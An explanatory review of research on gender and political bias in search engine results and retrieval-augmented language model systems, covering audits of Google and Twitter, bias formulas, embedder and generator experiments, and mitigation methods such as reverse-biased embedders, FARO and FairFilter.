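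The participants had almost no other information. They didn't know the job, and they saw a photograph of each applicant but no CV. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were testing, since they were asked about gender both before and after seeing the images.

Image search results have much less effect on people's beliefs about jobs they know. Kay and colleagues asked participants to estimate the share of women in various occupations, waited two weeks, showed them image results with an altered gender mix and asked again. The images accounted for about 7% of the new estimate. At that weight, replacing a page of men with a page of women would raise someone's estimate by about 7 percentage points.

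The effect was larger for parliament, whose makeup most people know only roughly. Rohrbach and colleagues showed British and American participants a page with about nine men for every woman. These participants then underestimated women's share of the lower house by 10.9 percentage points on average, while people who had seen a balanced page were almost exactly right. But women made up 22% to 29% of the people in the real Google results the same researchers audited, so those results would probably mislead people less than the experiment's page did.

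Search companies may have little commercial reason to remove gender stereotypes from their results. In a study by Kay and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to pages of results whose gender mix fitted the stereotype of the job. A company that tuned its ranking to such ratings could make the results more stereotyped without intending to.

### Which news outlets reach the top

The political audits found that a small number of outlets account for most appearances. In Trielli and Diakopoulos' data, 20 outlets accounted for 52.1% of all appearances in Top Stories, and CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* accounted for 23%. The top 20% of outlets, or 136 of them, accounted for 86%, a figure that The Washington Times (2019) mistakenly attributed to 20 outlets.

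Results for a single query could be even more concentrated. Searches for Rex Tillerson, then US Secretary of State, brought up 38 outlets in Google's box during the audit, but *The New York Times* and CNN together took three quarters of the places. Columbia Journalism Review describes a later audit of several platforms in which national outlets also appeared in search results far more often than local and regional ones.

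Outlets on the left accounted for 62.4% of the appearances in Top Stories, outlets on the right for 11.3%, and outlets without a rating for 26.3%. The ratings came from Facebook and reflected whether liberals or conservatives shared an outlet's stories more.

Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, built a similar scale from the links that registered Democrats and Republicans shared on Twitter. A site scores −1 if only Democrats shared it and +1 if only Republicans did. *The New York Times* scores −0.26 and Fox News +0.61. These scores describe an outlet's audience, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the outlet is neutral, and a *New York Times* report about a hurricane counts as slightly left-leaning whatever it contains.

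Robertson, Jiang and colleagues used the scale on search results collected from 187 people's browsers soon after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so giving higher-ranked results more weight moved the average to the right. The direction and size of the overall lean varied by query.

This finding and the left lean in Top Stories can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Trielli and Diakopoulos looked at which outlets appeared in the Top Stories box, while Robertson, Jiang and colleagues compared the top of a results page with the rest of it. A page can lean left as a whole and still have its most right-leaning results at the top.

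### Separating the pages from the ranking

To find out what ranking contributes, researchers need to know the slant of everything that could have appeared. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, set this out in a few short formulas. Let $s_i$ be the political score of item $i$, and suppose that $n$ items match the query $q$. The input bias is their plain average:

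$$IB(q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i$$

This is the slant that a user would see, on average, if the engine showed matching items at random. For the ranked list, the researchers take the average score of the top result, then of the top two, and so on down to rank $r$. The output bias is the average of those averages:

$$OB(q,r)=\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(\frac{1}{j}\sum_{i=1}^{j}s_i\right)$$

The items are numbered by rank, and the formula gives higher-ranked results more weight because people pay more attention to them. In a list of five, the top result counts for 46% of the total and the fifth for 4%. A language model that reads all five may not give the top one so much more weight.

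The ranking bias is the difference between the two:

$$RB(q,r)=OB(q,r)-IB(q)$$

Suppose negative scores mean left-leaning. If the relevant pages average −0.20 and the top results score −0.35, the ranking has added −0.15 to the slant of the pages. An auditor who recorded only the top results could not distinguish this engine from one whose relevant pages averaged 0 and whose ranking added the full −0.35.

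On the open web, nobody outside the search company can list all the relevant pages. Kulshrestha and colleagues therefore used Twitter, which let them collect the tweets that contained their search terms. They ran 25 queries during a December 2015 week that included a Republican and a Democratic presidential debate. Every ten minutes they saved the top 20 results for each query, and compared these with 8.2 million matching tweets. They scored each tweet by its author's politics, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed.

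Kulshrestha and colleagues give Democratic tweets positive scores. The table reverses their signs to match the other audits, so negative numbers lean Democratic.

| Queries | All matching tweets | Added by ranking | Top results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates | −0.38 | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Republican candidates | −0.07 | +0.18 | +0.11 |
| Donald Trump only | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.29 |
| Democratic debate | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.45 |
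| Republican debate | −0.28 | −0.04 | −0.32 |

Twitter's users leaned Democratic, and so did most of the tweets that matched the searches. Most of the slant in the top results for Democratic candidates was there before ranking, but ranking reversed the slant for Republican candidates. On average, ranking moved the results towards the party of the candidate being searched for, so it didn't favour one party throughout.

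Trump was an exception. Many of the people tweeting about him were Democrats, and ranking moved their tweets up. The researchers print a random sample of those that reached the top results, and most mock or criticise him.

The wording of a query could matter as much as the ranking. "Republican debate" and "#gopdebate" refer to the same event, but the top results for the first scored −0.53 and those for the second scored −0.04. A language model that writes its own queries chooses between such wordings every time it searches.

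The scores are rough because everything a Democrat tweets counts as Democratic. When crowd workers judged a tweet's text to be strongly partisan, their judgment matched the author's inferred party in about 75% of cases or more. For mild or neutral tweets, the two had little or no relationship.

Trielli and Diakopoulos tried something similar for Google. They used GDELT, a database that monitors news sites around the world, in place of a full list of relevant pages, and collected the articles published on 178 of their queries. Among articles from outlets with a known leaning, 69% in GDELT and 76% in Google's Top Stories came from left-leaning outlets. By this count, the available news already leaned left, and Google added about 7 percentage points.

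Counting how often each article appeared changes the result. About 85% of appearances with a known leaning went to outlets on the left, which would put Google's contribution closer to 15 points. Left-leaning articles seem to have stayed in the box longer.

Both estimates are shaky because the ratings covered only the 500 outlets that people shared most on Facebook, and 84% of the GDELT articles came from unrated outlets. If the thousands of smaller sites were politically balanced as a group, the left-leaning share of the news supply was below 69%, and Google added more of a left lean than estimated.

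### Politics, popularity or quality

Conservative critics took such results as evidence that Google favours the left. *The Washington Times* reported that many top hits came from a handful of left-leaning sources, and that Google insisted its results were apolitical. Techdirt's *Actual Research On Political Bias In Search Results Would Be Useful* (2018) gives the usual reply, citing an analysis in which left-wing news sites published more and attracted more links than right-wing ones. A ranking that rewards links would then put left-wing sites higher even if Google had no political intent.

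Kulshrestha and colleagues compared Twitter's own search ranking with rankings of the same tweets by retweets alone and by favourites alone, and measured the slant that each added. For Chris Christie, a Republican candidate, Twitter's ranking moved the results 0.41 towards the Republicans, ranking by retweets moved them 0.40, and ranking by favourites moved them 0.34. The three rankings added similar slants for most queries, but for "democratic debate" Twitter's ranking added only 0.05 towards the Democrats, while ranking by retweets added 0.21.

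So a ranking with no political rule in it can produce most of the slant. But the test is partly circular, because people retweet what they see, and Twitter's ranking affects what they see. It also concerns Twitter in 2015, and Google uses many other signals, including an article's age. In Top Stories, 83.5% of appearances went to articles less than a day old, which helps outlets with enough staff to publish all day.

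Political bias is harder to test for when a search engine ranks sites by quality. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) studied Google users in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* and found that strong Republicans generally visited more unreliable news sites than strong Democrats did. A ranking that pushed down unreliable sites would therefore push down more of what strong Republicans read. Whether that is a political bias depends partly on whether one trusts the reliability ratings, which came from earlier research and from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites.

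A better test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that are similar in number of links, output and reliability. If the right-leaning ones still ranked lower, popularity and quality could not explain the gap. None of these audits made that comparison, so they don't rule out a political preference at Google. But they also give little reason to believe in one, because popularity can explain much of the slant on Twitter, and in the 2017 browser data Google's ordering moved the results to the right.

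If the top results score −0.35, a language model that retrieves them gets left-leaning pages, whether they ranked highly because of politics, links or speed of publication. The cause matters to anyone who wants to fix the slant.

### What people see and what they choose

Many people worry that search engines show partisans only what they already believe. To test this, Robertson, Green and colleagues used a browser extension to record what volunteers saw on Google during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. They collected about 105,000 results pages from 276 people in 2018 and 228,000 from 459 people in 2020. They also recorded which results people followed and which news sites they visited overall.

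On the Twitter-based scale, the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was small in what Google showed them and larger in what they chose:

| Average gap in news partisanship | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, *The New York Times* and Fox News are about 0.87 apart. Differences in people's queries and in characteristics such as age largely explained the small gap in search results. Personalisation by party therefore seems to have been weak, at least among people willing to install a tracking extension.

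*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), a study of browsing records, found a similar pattern. It compared the audiences that reached news sites through Google Search with those that came by other routes. Participants placed themselves on a political scale from 0 to 10, and the average variance within a site's audience was 3.59 through Google and 2.92 without it. The difference is modest, equivalent to a typical spread of about 1.9 points instead of 1.7.

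These findings suggest that users' choices added more partisanship than Google's personalisation did. They don't show that Google's results were balanced, because the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' results would be zero even if everyone got the same left-leaning page. In AI search, software selects the pages instead of the user choosing among ten links, so a slant in the ranking affects what the user reads more directly.

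The extracts under search links can add their own slant. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) scored the wording of these extracts and of the pages they came from. The extracts were generally more partisan than the pages, for both left-leaning and right-leaning queries. One possible reason is that search engines tend to pick sentences containing the query's words, and the researchers' queries were partisan. An AI system that reads extracts instead of whole pages could pick up the same slant, and an audit that scores only the outlets would miss it.

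## Tests of retrievers, and of how much of their slant reaches the answer

Researchers who run their own retriever choose the corpus, so unlike outside auditors of Google, they know what the retriever could have returned. If they run the same queries through two retrievers on that corpus, any difference in the results comes from the retrievers.

### Neural rankers and gender

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) set the pattern for such tests in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* They compared BM25 with six neural rankers, which learn from examples what makes a passage relevant. The corpus was 8.8 million passages, and the queries were questions people had typed into Bing. Results about a man aren't a sign of bias when the search is for the king of ancient Rome, so crowd workers picked out 1,765 questions that don't refer to any gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

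One of their measures is the share of the top passages for a question that contain a male word, such as "he" or "man", minus the share that contain a female one. BM25's top five passages scored 0.030 on average, so the share with male words was 3 percentage points higher than the share with female words. Two rankers built on BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 0.059 and 0.057. Other versions count how often the words occur, or give more weight to higher-ranked passages, as Kulshrestha and colleagues did with tweets. In 92 of 96 comparisons, the neural ranker was more skewed towards men than BM25 was.

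The neural rankers only reordered passages that BM25 had already found, so the extra skew arose in the reordering. Some of it seems to come from the text used to train the rankers' word vectors. Four of the rankers could start with either random vectors or vectors pretrained on a large body of text. The pretrained vectors increased the skew or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 cases.

The size of the skew is less certain. Rekabsaz and Schedl chose their questions from those with the most skewed results, in either direction, so typical questions probably show less skew. The BERT rankers were also much better at finding the right passage. If the right passages mention men more often, a better ranker will return more of them even if it has no bias toward men.

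*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) avoids this problem by using documents that differ only in their gendered words. For the query "career opportunities nurse", one version recommends nursing to women, another to men and a third to "you". The researchers scored these versions for 118 queries with five small embedders. Many versions scored about the same. Where the scores differed, the neutral version tended to score highest, and the male version usually scored higher than the female one. Relevance can't explain the gap between the male and female versions, because they give the same information.

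Chen and colleagues ran an embedder on two versions of a document to find where the difference in their scores arises. They copied one internal value at a time from the higher-scoring run into the lower-scoring one and measured how far the score moved. The difference was already present in the gendered words' input embeddings, which are the vectors that represent single words before the model processes the sentence. In most of the embedders, it then passed through a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the last layers.

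The same heads also respond to words that the document shares with the query, so switching them off to remove the gender difference might make the embedder worse at finding relevant documents. The researchers tried a gentler method, adding a fixed vector to the heads' output, and could shift the scores towards either the female or the male versions. They warn that this may also disturb word matching. Adding a vector to the input embeddings shrank the gap whichever direction they chose, and they could not rule out that it had only added noise.

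### Queries that reveal who is asking

Real queries often reveal something about the person who wrote them. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested whether five embedders and BM25 respond to the asker's politics or dialect.

For politics, the researchers used about 17,000 news articles from AllSides, a company whose editors group coverage of the same story and rate it as left, centre or right. They kept only groups with equal numbers of left and right articles, so the corpus was balanced. GPT-5 mini then wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each pair about the same aspect of the same article. In one pair about the economics of a higher minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about how it would help low-paid workers, and the right-leaning one is about how it would harm jobs and small businesses.

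The lean of a query's results is the number of right-leaning articles among the top $k$, minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by $k$:

$$\text{lean}(q)=\frac{n_{\text{right}}-n_{\text{left}}}{k}$$

If the top ten articles are five from the right, three from the left and two from the centre, the lean is (5 − 3)/10, or +0.2. If the matching left-leaning query returns four articles from each side, its lean is 0, and the gap between the two queries is 0.2. A retriever unaffected by the asker's politics would have an average gap of zero.

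All six retrievers favoured articles that shared the query's lean, but the average gap was only 0.023 to 0.045. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one in a list of ten changes the list's lean by 0.2, so the gap amounts to one such swap in every four to nine pairs of queries. BM25 and OpenAI's embedder had the largest gaps.

Whether this is a bias is debatable, because an article about job losses is a better answer to a question about job losses, whoever asks it. Tang and colleagues tried to separate the asker's identity from the vocabulary by scoring how partisan each query's words were and removing the part of the gap that was associated with that score. Gaps of 0.018 to 0.038 remained. But the largest was for BM25, which only matches words, so the score must have missed much of the effect of vocabulary. The gaps that remain for the embedders may also be partly due to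 vocabulary.

The gaps were larger for 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums where people ask liberals or conservatives questions. Among the articles that two language models judged relevant, the gap between conservative and liberal askers ranged from 0.07 to 0.20. But these questions were not matched, so some of the gap probably comes from differences in what liberals and conservatives ask about.

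A model that rewrites the user's question for search could make a loaded question neutral and remove the effect, or copy the user's wording and preserve the effect. Tang and colleagues didn't test generators, so their results don't show which is more common.

The second half of their study concerns African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Retrievers had to find the original reply to each question among 112,165 replies that doctors had written on a health website. A retriever scores 1 if it ranks that reply first, 1/2 if second and 1/10 if tenth. When software rewrote 4,999 questions from what the researchers call White Mainstream English into African American Language, the average score fell by 0.023 to 0.051. The researchers think this drop overstates the effect of dialect, because the software garbled some words, for example turning "I'm" into "Shems".

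They also compared 647 real questions in African American Language with 659 in mainstream English. GPT-5 mini then translated the first group into mainstream English, and the retrievers searched again:

| Retriever | Gap between the two groups of real questions | Gain from translation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.064 | 0.000 |
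| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| BM25 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| BGE-large | 0.034 | 0.032 |

Translation closed about half of the gap or more for Nemotron, BM25 and BGE, so dialect does seem to make these retrievers perform worse. It didn't help the other three, so dialect is a weak explanation for their gaps, unless the translations lost as much medical detail as they gained in clarity. The two groups also asked about different subjects, and replies on some subjects may be harder to find. For example, words such as "periods" and "baby" were more common in the African American Language questions.

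### From the documents to the answer

None of these tests included a generator, so they show what text a language model might be given but not how that text would affect its answer. *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) varied the retriever and generator of a RAG system, along with a refiner that condenses the retrieved text and a judger that decides whether to retrieve at all. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that the retriever and the generator were both main sources of bias. But the study mostly measured whether systems perform equally well for different demographic groups. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves out stereotypes in the answers.

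Kim and colleagues measured how much of a retriever's slant gets through. They describe the bias of a system's answers with a linear model:

$$R=s\cdot E+L+e$$

Here $R$ is the bias of the answers with retrieval, $E$ is the bias of the documents that the embedder ranks first, and $L$ is the generator's baseline bias. As before, −1 means entirely male or liberal and +1 means entirely female or conservative. The sensitivity $s$ is how much $R$ changes when $E$ changes by one unit. At $s=1$ they change equally, and at $s=0$ the documents' slant has no effect on the answers. The remainder $e$ covers everything else, such as documents that are irrelevant or badly written.

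To estimate $s$, the researchers needed embedders with many different biases. They trained 60 versions of one small embedder, GTE-base, to favour documents about women and another 60 to favour conservative documents. From each set they chose 20 versions, spread evenly across the range of bias, and connected each to six generators. In each of the resulting 240 systems, the generator read only the top document.

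For every generator, the bias of the answers rose roughly linearly with the bias of the documents. Asked who is known for leading a civil rights movement, Llama 3.1 405B named Martin Luther King Jr. when the original embedder returned a page about him, and Rosa Parks when a retrained embedder returned a page about her.

The generators followed political documents less closely. For one question about the government's role in the move to renewable energy, a retrained embedder returned a Republican text that favoured free markets. Llama 3.1 8B then chose the free-market answer, but Gemma 2 9B chose government investment.

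All six generators were more sensitive on gender than on politics. The form of the questions may partly explain this. A page about Rosa Parks contains a name the generator can copy, while a political text only gives reasons to choose between two answers already in the prompt.

With the original embedder, Llama 8B shifted the most of any generator on gender, from −0.52 to −0.62. On politics, retrieval moved the three Llama models and Mistral towards the centre by between 0.29 and 0.39. The political documents were much less liberal than these four generators were on their own.

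The gender result is harder to explain. The top documents averaged −0.25, less male than any generator's baseline, yet the answers stayed at −0.51 or below. This may be because a page that mentions both men and women, or nobody, counts as neutral, but the generator still has to name someone, and its own bias toward men can lead it to name a man.

### Why a neutral embedder is often not enough

The linear model also gives the embedder bias that would make the answers even. Setting $R$ to zero and solving for $E$ gives

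$$E=-\frac{L+e}{s}$$

A neutral embedder ($E=0$) leads to even answers only if $L+e$ is zero. If the generator still leans one way when it reads balanced documents, the embedder has to favor documents that lean the other way, which Kim and colleagues call reverse-biasing the embedder.

The table shows the embedder bias at which they found the answers to be balanced. The last two columns are rough estimates that assume the original embedder lies exactly on the fitted line. For Llama 8B on politics, the bias of the answers rises from −0.50 to 0 as the bias of the documents rises from −0.43 to +0.40, so the sensitivity is about 0.50/0.83, or 0.6.

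| Generator and topic | Answers with the original embedder | Embedder bias that gives even answers | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated answers with a neutral embedder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, gender | −0.62 | +0.38 | 1.0 | −0.37 |
| Llama 8B, politics | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0.6 | −0.24 |
| Llama 405B, politics | −0.47 | +0.04 | 1.0 | −0.04 |
| Mistral 7B, politics | −0.52 | +0.53 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
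| Gemma 27B, politics | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 | +0.02 |

With a neutral embedder, Llama 405B's answers on politics would be nearly balanced, but Llama 8B's would still lean liberal. If every document were either liberal or conservative, about 70% of the top documents given to Llama 8B would have to be conservative to cancel that lean. Gemma 27B was almost balanced from the start, and it has low sensitivity to the slant of the documents, so changing them would hardly affect its answers.

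The remainder $e$ is also sizable in these estimates. On politics, Llama 8B scored −0.85 alone but would score about −0.24 with a neutral embedder, so $e$ is about +0.61. Without $e$, bringing the score to zero would take an embedder bias of 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4, which is impossible because the scale ends at 1. The prompts may explain much of $e$. When the generator had a document, its prompt included an instruction to choose the best answer based on the context, which could weaken the generator's own lean whatever the document's politics. A developer therefore has to test the generator with documents to find the right embedder, because measuring it alone isn't enough.

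Sometimes no embedder is biased enough to offset the language model's own lean. With invented numbers, for example, if $L+e$ is −0.3 and the sensitivity is 0.2, the embedder would need a bias of +1.5, which is more than any embedder can have. Kim and colleagues found this in Qwen 2 7B, which had a strong political lean and responded too little to the documents.

The political figures depend on GPT-4o mini, which labelled each document's view as liberal or conservative. In a check with three categories (left, centre and right), it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Random errors in these labels would pull $E$ towards zero and make the generators look more sensitive than they are. The scale also runs only from liberal to conservative, so a libertarian argument for open borders and lower taxes doesn't fit well anywhere on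 it.

### What reverse-biasing costs

Kim and colleagues checked whether the reverse-biased embedders still worked for ordinary searches by scoring how relevant the top result was on seven standard retrieval tests. The original embedder scored 0.526. The embedders that balanced the answers scored 0.519 to 0.528 for gender and 0.481 to 0.526 for politics, a drop of at most about 9%.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, without training the embedder, that moves each query's vector towards the word "female" or "republican". This could also balance the answers, but the retrieval score fell to between 0.38 and 0.42 for gender and as low as 0.37 for politics. The method alters every query, including those unrelated to gender or politics.

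A reverse-biased embedder suits only the generator the developer chose it for. Mistral needs an embedder with a political bias of +0.53 for neutral answers. If a developer kept that embedder but replaced Mistral with Llama 405B, the estimates above imply that the answers would score about +0.49. The system would then be about as conservative as Llama 405B was liberal with the original embedder. Small changes to the corpus were less of a problem. The best embedder for a balanced corpus was still the best when the researchers tilted the corpus slightly.

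The sources also become less balanced as the answers become more balanced. With a bias of +0.53, about three quarters of the top documents would be conservative, so someone who follows the citations would see a strong tilt to the right even though the answers are evenly split. Whether a developer should balance the answers or the sources depends on how people use the system, which the standard retrieval tests can't show.

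### Random rankings and filters

Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, aimed instead to spread exposure more fairly among sources. They used rankings with a random element, so that different relevant documents appear near the top at different times. Fairer exposure is valuable to publishers even if the answers stay the same.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the same idea reduces bias in answers. For each question, they picked one of the top three or eight documents at random, favoring those more similar to the question. Neither the documents nor the answers became noticeably less biased, because most of the top eight were already about men or liberal-leaning. Even a balanced shortlist would only make retrieval neutral, and most of the generators needed retrieval biased the other way to give neutral answers.

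Zhang, Li and colleagues developed two ways to reduce stereotypes. For FairFT, the researchers give the generator one candidate document at a time and record how likely it is to give the fair answer. They then retrain the retriever to give higher scores to the documents that helped most. FairFilter doesn't change the retriever, but asks the generator to reject documents that could bias its answer. A second prompt restores any rejected documents essential to the question.

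The test asked models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences, such as a claim that Black people never tell the truth. The table shows how often they agreed when a dense retriever supplied web pages:

| Generator | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With FairFT | With FairFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 57.1% | 24.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 25.0% | 22.0% | 4.2% |
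| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.6% | 23.3% | 25.6% |

FairFT helped the smallest model a lot and the others little or not at all. FairFilter almost eliminated the problem for the two Llama models but made Mistral and GPT-4o mini slightly worse. For every model except Mistral, FairFilter moved the result back towards what it was without retrieval. This suggests that FairFilter works mainly by removing documents, which helps models that retrieval had made worse but hurts those it had made better, such as GPT-4o mini. Mistral may be bad at spotting stereotypes, since it agreed with a third of them when it had no documents.

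Neither remedy seems to reduce accuracy much. On a separate set of factual questions about subjects such as films and finance, accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point for all four generators. The largest loss came when FairFilter checked pages from BM25 for the smallest Llama, whose accuracy fell from 16.9% to 14.2%. But few documents about films or finance are likely to look prejudiced, so the filter would rarely reject them. The test didn't cover harder questions, such as those about discrimination in hiring, for which the most useful documents may describe the stereotypes that the filter is meant to detect.

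### Several documents at once

Deployed systems usually give the generator more than one document. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended the linear model so that each position in the list has its own weight:

$$R=\sum_{p=1}^{k}w_p\,E_p+b$$

$E_p$ is the average bias of the documents in position $p$, and $w_p$ is how strongly the answers respond to that position. The last term, $b$, combines the generator's baseline with the remainder.

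Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator reads two documents, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and that $b$ is −0.2. Making the answers even would require a bias of +0.4 in the first position if only that one were changed, or about +0.67 in the second. Changing the position to which the generator responds most is therefore more efficient, unless the only suitable documents for it are much less relevant.

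To estimate each position's weight, the researchers built the lists themselves, setting the probability that each position would hold, for example, a conservative document. They tested many combinations of these probabilities on four generators, using lists of two, three and five documents. On politics, Llama 8B and Gemma 9B depended most on the first documents, while Qwen 2.5 7B gave all the documents similar weight. Individual positions had less influence in longer lists.

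The model predicted political bias well, explaining 90% to 99% of the variation among combinations that the researchers had left out when fitting it. It was weaker on gender with longer lists, and explained only 40% for Gemma with five documents. Gemma often refused to answer these questions, and a refusal counts as zero bias. Some positions had negative weights, which means that documents about women in those positions made the answers slightly more male. A simple sum cannot explain why, so the documents probably affect one another in ways the model leaves out.

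Their remedy, FARO, uses these weights to choose the documents. For each question, it starts with the 20 documents most similar to the query and gives each one an adjusted score for each position:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{relevance}-\frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a$$

Here $a$ is +1 for a female or conservative document and −1 for a male or liberal one, and $|Q|$ is the number of questions. A negative $\mu$ favours female or conservative documents, and a positive $\mu$ favours male or liberal ones. FARO tries 81 values of $\mu$ and keeps the most relevant set of rankings whose predicted bias is between −0.1 and +0.1.

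The actual answers also ended up in that range in 17 of 24 combinations of generator, topic and list length. With five documents, Llama 8B's political bias went from −0.25 to +0.04 with almost no loss of relevance. Qwen was harder to correct. With three documents, its political bias went from −0.47 to +0.05, but relevance fell to 0.81. On this relevance scale, 1 means the most similar documents available and 0 means the least similar of the 20.

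Correcting gender bias reduced relevance more because the corpus of biographies was mostly about men. The retriever's top documents scored −0.80, as did Llama 8B's answers with one or two documents, while Llama's answers without documents were nearly even at −0.07. FARO brought the two-document answers to +0.02 but lowered relevance to 0.89. It failed for Gemma on politics, where it kept the most relevant documents and the answers stayed at about −0.13 to −0.16, apparently because the linear model had predicted that Gemma's answers were already within the limit.

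Relevance here means the embedder's own similarity score. The questions have no single correct answer, so Zhao and colleagues could not check whether the less similar documents made answers less accurate. A fall to 0.81 might be harmless if the 20 candidates are all good, or serious if only the first few address the question.

FARO and reverse-biasing also balance answers only on average. A system that always gives the conservative answer on immigration and the liberal one on climate can have a bias score of exactly zero, even though each user gets only one side of the issue they asked about. An average is a sensible target for questions about famous athletes when a single answer can name only one person. But most people would probably want an answer about the minimum wage to include both sides, and neither method is designed to provide that.

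## Experiments that change the slant, order or source of documents

Kim and colleagues changed what a generator reads by retraining the embedder. Researchers can also choose the documents directly. They change the documents' slant, order or source names, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answers change.

### BBQ and its score

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) is a set of very short stories about two people from different social groups. Each story comes with a question and three possible answers: one person, the other person or "unknown". In the ambiguous version of a story, nothing points to either person, so only "unknown" is correct. In one such story, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them is the secretary. A second version adds the missing evidence, for example that the woman was running the meeting and the man was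 taking the notes, so the correct answer is the man. This version catches models that look unbiased only because they always answer "unknown".

For the ambiguous questions, Zhang and colleagues subtract the number of counter-stereotyped answers from the number of stereotyped ones and divide by the number of questions. On a 100-point scale, the score is

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}-n_{\text{counter}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

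If a model gives the stereotyped answer to 140 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, the counter-stereotyped answer to 60 and "unknown" to the other 800, its score is 100 × (140 − 60)/1,000, or 8.

A model that gave 500 stereotyped and 500 counter-stereotyped answers would score zero, the same as one that always answered "unknown", even though all its answers would be unfounded. The score therefore needs to be read together with accuracy, which for these questions is the share of "unknown" answers. Accuracy also limits the score, since a model that answers "unknown" 98% of the time can't score above 2.

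For stories that give enough information to answer the question, the score is the model's accuracy when the correct answer fits the stereotype minus its accuracy when the correct answer goes against it.

### Stereotyped, mixed and anti-stereotyped documents

Zhang and colleagues used 64,142 sentences from nine datasets as documents, covering gender, age, race and religion. Most of the sentences come in pairs, such as a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men. This let the researchers build one collection of stereotyped sentences, one of anti-stereotyped sentences and one that mixed the two. They tested 16 generators on the gender questions with each collection and with no documents.

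Stereotyped documents raised the score on ambiguous gender questions for all 16 models, by about 8 points on average. For ten of the models, the 95% confidence intervals with and without documents did not overlap. With the mixed collection, scores rose for eight models and fell for eight, and the only change with non-overlapping intervals was a decrease.

The table shows the results for two of the least biased models. The two middle columns follow from the published scores and accuracy, assuming every answer other than "unknown" named one of the two people.

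| Model and documents | "Unknown" | Stereotyped answers | Counter-stereotyped answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Instruct, none | 98.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% | −0.45 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct, stereotyped | 86.2% | 13.0% | 0.8% | 12.21 |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct, anti-stereotyped | 84.1% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 0.79 |
| o4-mini, none | 95.9% | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.12 |
| o4-mini, stereotyped | 86.5% | 11.6% | 1.9% | 9.67 |
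| o4-mini, anti-stereotyped | 80.3% | 12.3% | 7.4% | 4.81 |

Qwen had an almost perfect score of 0.79 with anti-stereotyped documents, but about 16% of its answers were unfounded, compared with 2% when it read nothing. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, gave slightly more stereotyped answers after reading anti-stereotyped sentences than after reading stereotyped ones. Any sentence about men and women seems to make these models more likely to guess, and its slant then affects whom they name. Zhang and colleagues write that anti-stereotyped documents lowered every model's score, but their figures show small rises for three models, including these two.

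The experiment had no condition with ten sentences on an unrelated topic, so the comparison with no documents mixes the effect of slant with the effect of supplying any text about gender. Comparing the two slanted collections with each other avoids this problem and shows a difference of about 11 points for Qwen-72B-Instruct and 5 for o4-mini.

Retrieval raised Qwen-72B-Instruct's bias score from about zero to 12. Zhang and colleagues describe this bias as "amplified" because they compare it with the model's own answers without retrieval. Its answers were still much less biased than the documents, since a model that always followed ten stereotyped documents would score close to 100.

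The stereotyped documents mattered much less when the story gave enough evidence to settle the answer. Qwen-72B-Instruct's score went from 1.19 without documents to −0.50 with stereotyped ones, and o4-mini's went from −4.56 to −3.77. Only three of the 16 models had intervals that didn't overlap between the two conditions, though Mistral's score rose from 0.50 to 14.09. o4-mini answered correctly about 96% of the time whatever it read.

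### Mixtures, retrievers and languages

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of stereotyped documents in the collection:

| Stereotyped share of the collection | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 10.2 | 11.5 | 15.4 | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | −8.4 | −5.3 | −3.1 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The scores rise at every step, which is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a single comparison would be. As the share of stereotyped documents rose from 25% to 75%, ten more percentage points added a little under 2 points to the score.

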